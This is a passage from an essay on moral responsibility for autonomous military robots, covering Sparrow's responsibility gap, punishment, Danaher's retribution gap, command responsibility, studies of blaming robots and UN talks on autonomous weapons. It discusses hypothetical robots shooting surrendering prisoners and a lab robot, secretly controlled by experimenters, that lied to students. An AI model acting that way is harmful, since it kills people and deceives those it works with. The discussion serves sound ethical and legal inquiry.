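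1. It is wrong to fight with a kind of weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does, until it becomes unfair to hold them responsible.
3. The same is true of the officer who sends it into battle.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible, because we cannot punish it.
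5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow supports the first step by arguing that if nobody answers for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, too, no court can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that wars will always involve some accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that regularly cause such deaths. He makes the same objection to anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides who will step on them.

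The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can do things its programmers never encouraged. If the aircraft really chose to bomb the column, the officer would be answering for somebody else's decision. Blaming the officer is more tempting than blaming the programmers because we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose where to land.

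Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the first step. As Zac Cogley explains in The Gradient, they compare military robots with bridges. If a bridge correctly designed to survive the worst rain in 500 years collapses under even heavier rain and heavy traffic, nobody is to blame and building it was not wrong. Likewise, they argue, an army may use robots if the robots endanger civilians less than human troops would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

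Cogley thinks this is right for a weapon that mistakes a lorry for a tank. But if an army trained a battalion better than any before it and one of the soldiers committed a war crime, the quality of the training would not settle whether that soldier deserved blame. Sparrow's aircraft is more like the soldier than the bridge, because it knew the column was surrendering.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that can decide to kill people but cannot answer for it. He uses child soldiers to show that this combination is possible. They make decisions that the adults who give them orders do not control. Sparrow notes that sending a child assassin could be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child might still kill someone else. Because children do not fully understand what killing means, it is not appropriate to punish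 them. If they massacre civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow concludes that there is a middle region, with fuzzy borders, between things like landmines, whose effects are the responsibility of whoever put them there, and agents who answer for themselves. A being in this region has enough of a mind that its actions are no longer simply somebody else's, but not enough to be fully responsible for them. He finds it easy to imagine machines entering this region, but hard to imagine them becoming fully responsible agents.

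But when child soldiers kill villagers, most people blame the adults who armed the children. A recruiter cannot excuse himself by saying that he could not control them, because it was wrong to arm people he could not control and who did not understand killing. Likewise, someone who lets a tiger loose in a market is to blame when it bites people, even though he did not choose whom it would bite. Sparrow could reply that the recruiter is responsible for his recklessness and not for each killing. That may be so, but recklessness with people's lives can be nearly as bad as murder, and the villagers' families would at least have someone to hold responsible.

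It is harder to blame the officer if sending the machine was not reckless. Suppose the aircraft has flown a thousand missions with fewer mistakes than human pilots make, and then bombs the column. The officer took a reasonable risk. If the aircraft is in the middle region, there is a real responsibility gap, though such gaps should be rarer than Sparrow feared.

A and B are above the middle region. B is younger than any child soldier, but it understood killing and surrender as well as an adult does.

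### Whether blame requires punishment

Sparrow's fourth step is about machines in general. He thinks that anyone who deserves blame must also be a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, imprison it, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow doubts that this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If the victims' relatives asked whether it had suffered enough, we could not satisfy them by saying that its gears needed oil or that it had been unable to play chess online. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent.

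As the previous section explained, a robot that met this condition would be a person whose life the army was risking. But the condition is doubtful, because people often blame one another without punishing anybody. A woman who learns that her brother lied to her about their father's will may tell him what she thinks of him and stop trusting him. He deserves this, whether or not anyone is entitled to make him suffer. Sparrow allows that we may be unable to punish a particular wrongdoer, and requires only that we can imagine doing so. Yet even if the brother were so placid that no punishment could upset him, he would still deserve his sister's blame for lying.

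Punishment may not require felt suffering either. The legal philosopher John Danaher describes it as involving "some harm or setback to interests". A prisoner whose business fails while she is in jail has lost something, even if she is content in her cell. A has friends and might want to go back to teaching, so ten years in prison would set back its interests even if it had no feelings.

Cogley's reply concerns simpler robots that feel no pain, are not moral patients, and have good judgment only in military matters. He argues that any robot able to work among people in wartime will have to respond to blame. Fixed rules would not be enough because human behaviour is too hard to predict, and people learn how to act in new situations partly from others' criticism. A useful robot would therefore need what Cogley calls "machine guilt". It would represent that an act was wrong and how serious the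 wrong was, and revise its judgment of similar acts as a result.

Cogley considers this a hard but not impossible engineering problem. Noah Goodall has proposed that people score the actions in recordings and simulations of car crashes for a neural network to learn from. Cogley thinks an army could do the same with recordings of battles. Ronald Arkin and colleagues have already written rudimentary software that uses a simple form of guilt.

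Suppose Sparrow's aircraft has machine guilt, and it bombed the column because other enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender and opened fire. Cogley thinks it deserves blame, because blaming it marks the bombing as wrong and calls on the aircraft to admit this. The aircraft can do so by reporting that it has changed its judgment. The army could then disable or destroy it to express condemnation. Cogley writes "punish\*" for this, since the aircraft cannot be harmed in the usual sense. Punishing\* it would still teach other robots and might restore trust. It would not satisfy anyone who wanted to see the culprit in pain, but Cogley thinks such wishes should make us question how we punish humans.

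Whether an agent deserves blame does not seem to depend on whether it can learn from it. A spam filter changes its behaviour when a user marks a mistake, yet nobody thinks it deserves blame. A general who ordered a massacre and will never regret it deserves blame even though blame will teach him nothing. Cogley's robot is a better candidate for blame than the spam filter because it can recognise a surrender as a reason to hold its fire. If it can do that in the way Semler requires, it may deserve blame, with machine guilt as a useful addition.

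In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note for the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) doubt that we can hold a robot to account if it does not care. They imagine a man, John, who knows right from wrong but is incapable of caring about anything. Rewards and punishments might change what John does, but he would otherwise be indifferent to both. They think that today's robots are like John, and that we should trace responsibility for what these robots do back to humans.

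Copies pose another difficulty, according to St Amant and colleagues, because investigators looking for a guilty robot might find one that says it is only an exact copy, or that its software has been updated since the crime. Engineers who discover a fault usually correct it in every copy. If the copies are moral agents, this amounts to blaming them for what they would have done in the same circumstances. St Amant and colleagues compare this to a neighbourhood where almost everybody drives slowly through a stop sign and one driver hits a child. The other drivers were just as negligent, but it seems unreasonable to blame them for the child's injury.

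If B's makers had built nineteen more recruits to the same specification, the army would have good reason to watch them more closely after the shooting. But they are persons and have not shot anybody, so the army would have no more right to retrain them by rewriting their values than to drug a murderer's brothers.

### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, is mainly interested in civilian robots such as self-driving cars. He distinguishes two things that people may want after a robot has hurt somebody. One is compensation. Negligence law may not provide it if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the accident, but legislators can solve this by making manufacturers pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. The other is retribution, which is harder to arrange:

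1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for somebody who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more tasks.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the humans behind them.
4. Often neither the robots nor the humans will deserve it.
5. So there will be a retribution gap, in which people want retribution but can find no appropriate target.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people matched punishments to how blameworthy an offender was, even when they said they favoured deterrence. For the fourth, he doubts that robots will have the mental states that blame requires. He also expects large teams to build them, so each person would bear only a small share of any human blame. He adds that punishing something that is not human seldom satisfies people. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the public wanted bankers punished,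 not just banks.

Danaher admits that a strict retributivist should see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The gap is between people's desire to punish someone and what they would be right to do. That desire may lead them to punish a scapegoat. For example, a government could imprison a blameless officer to satisfy voters.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies to Danaher by attacking the retributive intuitions themselves. If that argument succeeds, the families of the dead have no good reason to want anyone to suffer. They would probably still want it, so the risk of scapegoating would remain.

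People might also be satisfied with punishing the robot, whether or not it deserved to be punished. Danaher mentions the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that we would only be tricking ourselves, and that manufacturers might deliberately build robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

A's crime need not leave a retribution gap, since A can deserve blame for it. But the prisoners' families might not believe that prison means anything to a robot, and a court would have to explain what A would lose by being imprisoned.

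### Sharing the blame

Sparrow's second and third steps rely on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is false of hired killers, who act on their own reasons and could refuse the contract, because their clients are guilty of murder too. In a note, Sparrow calls the principle an oversimplification and allows that others can share responsibility if they assist an agent or are responsible for the circumstances in which it acts. This is a large concession, because both are true of a robot soldier's programmers and officers.

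Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, says that assigning responsibility to one party does not necessarily reduce another's. A superior who gives a subordinate responsibility for something keeps their own. He cites the doctrine of command responsibility, which the law of war applies to officers whose troops commit crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or had reason to know in the circumstances, that the troops were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

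The soldiers who did the killing remain guilty. The commander is responsible for a failure of command, and so could not escape the charge by arguing that the soldiers made their own choices.

Danaher considers a wider version for robots, under which a company's senior managers would answer for whatever its robots did. Managers would know the rule in advance and might take more care. But even a manager who had been as careful as possible could go to prison, which the court's rule for commanders would not allow. Stephen Kershnar suggests that whoever deploys a robot could be strictly liable for what it does. Cogley makes a similar objection to this rule, that it provides somebody to punish who may not deserve it.

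If the officer who sent Sparrow's aircraft was not at fault, command responsibility does not close the gap. Hellström suggests that societies might decide to accept responsibility collectively, as they do with traffic. We know that a speed limit will lead to some deaths, but we rarely hold anyone responsible for choosing it. That may be acceptable for crashes, but it would be a poor answer to the family of someone an aircraft killed on purpose.

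### What makers owe a grown robot

Sparrow compares blaming the programmers of an autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Hellström points out that parents share responsibility for what small children do. Together, these comparisons suggest that the makers' share of responsibility should shrink as a robot grows up, though it need not disappear. If parents taught their son to regard foreigners as vermin and he kills a foreigner at thirty, both he and his parents are to blame.

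Makers also know things that parents do not. Suppose A's makers discover, ten years after switching it on, that robots with its temperament tend to become callous after long periods in combat. They should tell A, just as parents should tell an adult daughter about a disease that runs in the family. Because A is a person, they may not secretly alter its temperament. Once told, A could ask for help or a transfer away from the front. If the makers kept quiet to protect their reputation, they would share the blame for what A did later.

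B's makers owed it more because it left their care after a week and had nobody else to turn to. They should at least have stayed in touch with B and told the army how little B had experienced.

### Dividing the blame for the two shootings

Suppose everyone else did their job. The officers taught both robots the rules about prisoners, had no warning of the shootings, and reported them at once. The makers tested both designs carefully and told the army the truth about them. Then only the robots can be to blame for the killings.

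Both robots are then to blame on structural accounts, and also on Fischer's and Mele's. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, both are excused, which leaves two responsibility gaps. The view in Gudmunsen's thesis could leave one. If B is still mainly a product of its specification, it has an excuse, and there might be nobody to blame for its crime, because its makers neither wanted the killings nor could have foreseen them. Sceptics about free will blame nobody for either crime.

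Sparrow's own principles would blame both robots, provided that they can suffer.

Now suppose that after a friend's death A told its lieutenant that the next prisoners would never reach the camp, and the lieutenant laughed. The lieutenant had a clear warning and did nothing, so he is to blame if anyone is. His blame does not reduce A's share. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, though, only the lieutenant is to blame for the deaths.

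The makers' share of the blame also depends on what they did. B's makers rushed it into the army, but that mainly wronged B. They would share the blame for the shooting if they had also made the shooting more likely, for instance by giving B a hatred of the enemy so that it would want to enlist. B would then have a partial excuse, but only a partial one, because it could still recognise the raised hands as a reason not to fire. If A's makers had given A the same hatred, they would share the blame too, because the hatred would be just as dangerous even though they had left A's career open.

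### Experiments on blaming machines

Psychologists have studied whom people blame. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Each student could win $20 by finding at least seven items in a short time. The experimenters made the task easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie insisted that the student had found only five. Some students accused it of lying or cheating. According to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65% said in interviews that Robovie was at least partly to blame. None thought a vending machine would be accountable, as Cogley reports in The Gradient, and most thought a human would be fully accountable.

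Hidden experimenters were controlling Robovie, although 71% of the students believed it was acting on its own. The students who blamed the robot blamed it for what the experimenters made it do. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily people can blame the wrong party than of whether robots deserve blame.

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a military dilemma. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence, but only 51% were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. Those who judged the machines held them to the same standard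 as the pilot, and more than 80% said the agent should launch the missile.

But how much more they blamed an agent for one decision than for the other depended on whether the agent was a human or a machine. Malle's group suggests that people see a pilot as part of a military organisation that can justify the pilot's decisions, and are less ready to see a machine that way. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later review of such research, also reports that many people judge machines' life-and-death decisions morally and expect machines to follow the same norms as humans.

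Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared a much wider range of things. They asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a dinner plate to an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26. To measure moral agency, participants rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The averages included:

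| Entity | Moral agency (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Adult human | 94.28 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 54.58 |
| Roomba | 23.20 |
| Dinner plate | 9.33 |

The car's score was about the same as a chimpanzee's and lower than a corporation's. Participants rated every AI system, including the car and a robot puppy, as less capable of pleasure and pain than an ant. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency, so participants were not simply giving the highest moral scores to the best planners.

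The car may have scored highest because cars can kill people. The first question, about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm somebody, may partly measure how bad the harm would be. It also seems unlikely that many participants would imprison a chimpanzee for manslaughter, so a score in the fifties cannot mean that they regarded the car as a moral agent in the sense that matters for A and B.

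Other studies suggest that manufacturers could influence who gets the blame. In an experiment that both Danaher and Hellström cite, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it made a decision itself than when it asked a human to confirm the decision. They blamed it less if it explained what it was doing. Danaher thinks such explanations should arguably make no difference, because a robot doesn't deserve less blame just because it described what it was about to do.

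Findings like these can help predict how jurors or bereaved families will react, and whether a company could deflect blame onto its product, but they cannot show that a robot deserves blame. Cogley mentions that medieval courts executed pigs for murder and condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg, and a survey at the time might have found broad support for both. Even on an approach like P. F. Strawson's, which starts from people's resentment, the resentment has to be fitting. The students would presumably have stopped resenting Robovie if they had met the person controlling it.

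None of the participants was judging a robot like A or B, either. People's opinions of a vacuum cleaner are weak evidence of what they would think of a robot that had worked as a teacher and later shot prisoners.

### Accountability in the United Nations talks

In 2019, states taking part in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, adopted guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons systems because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". At a conference in December 2021, participants failed to agree on any restrictions but reaffirmed the principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

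The principles are not a treaty, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* says that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for the weak result.

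The principle makes good sense for the weapons that diplomats have in mind. Without it, an officer whose drone had bombed a village could blame the drone. But it does not guarantee that the human has made a real decision. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose screen marks other aircraft as friends or enemies. If a computer has marked a friendly aircraft as an enemy and the pilot shoots it down, a human pressed the button but relied on the computer's classification. States that want to keep humans accountable will also have to make sure that those humans have the time and information to judge for themselves whether the machine is right.

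For a robot person, the principle could mean two things. It could mean that commanders cannot pass their own accountability to a robot. That is true of A and B, as it is of human privates. A general who orders a massacre remains accountable for it, however many soldiers freely take part. The principle could also mean that only humans can ever be accountable. A court that wanted to try somebody for A's crime would then have to find a human, even if A's officers had done everything right. That would be unfair to the officers, and it would treat A as less than the person it is.

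A treaty could make an exception for robot persons, but armies would then have a reason to call their drones persons whenever something went wrong. To guard against this, an independent court could decide whether a robot is a person before anyone accuses it of a crime, and its decision could apply for all other purposes too. An army that wanted A to stand trial as a person would also have had to pay it, let it leave at the end of its term, and count its death as the loss of a soldier.
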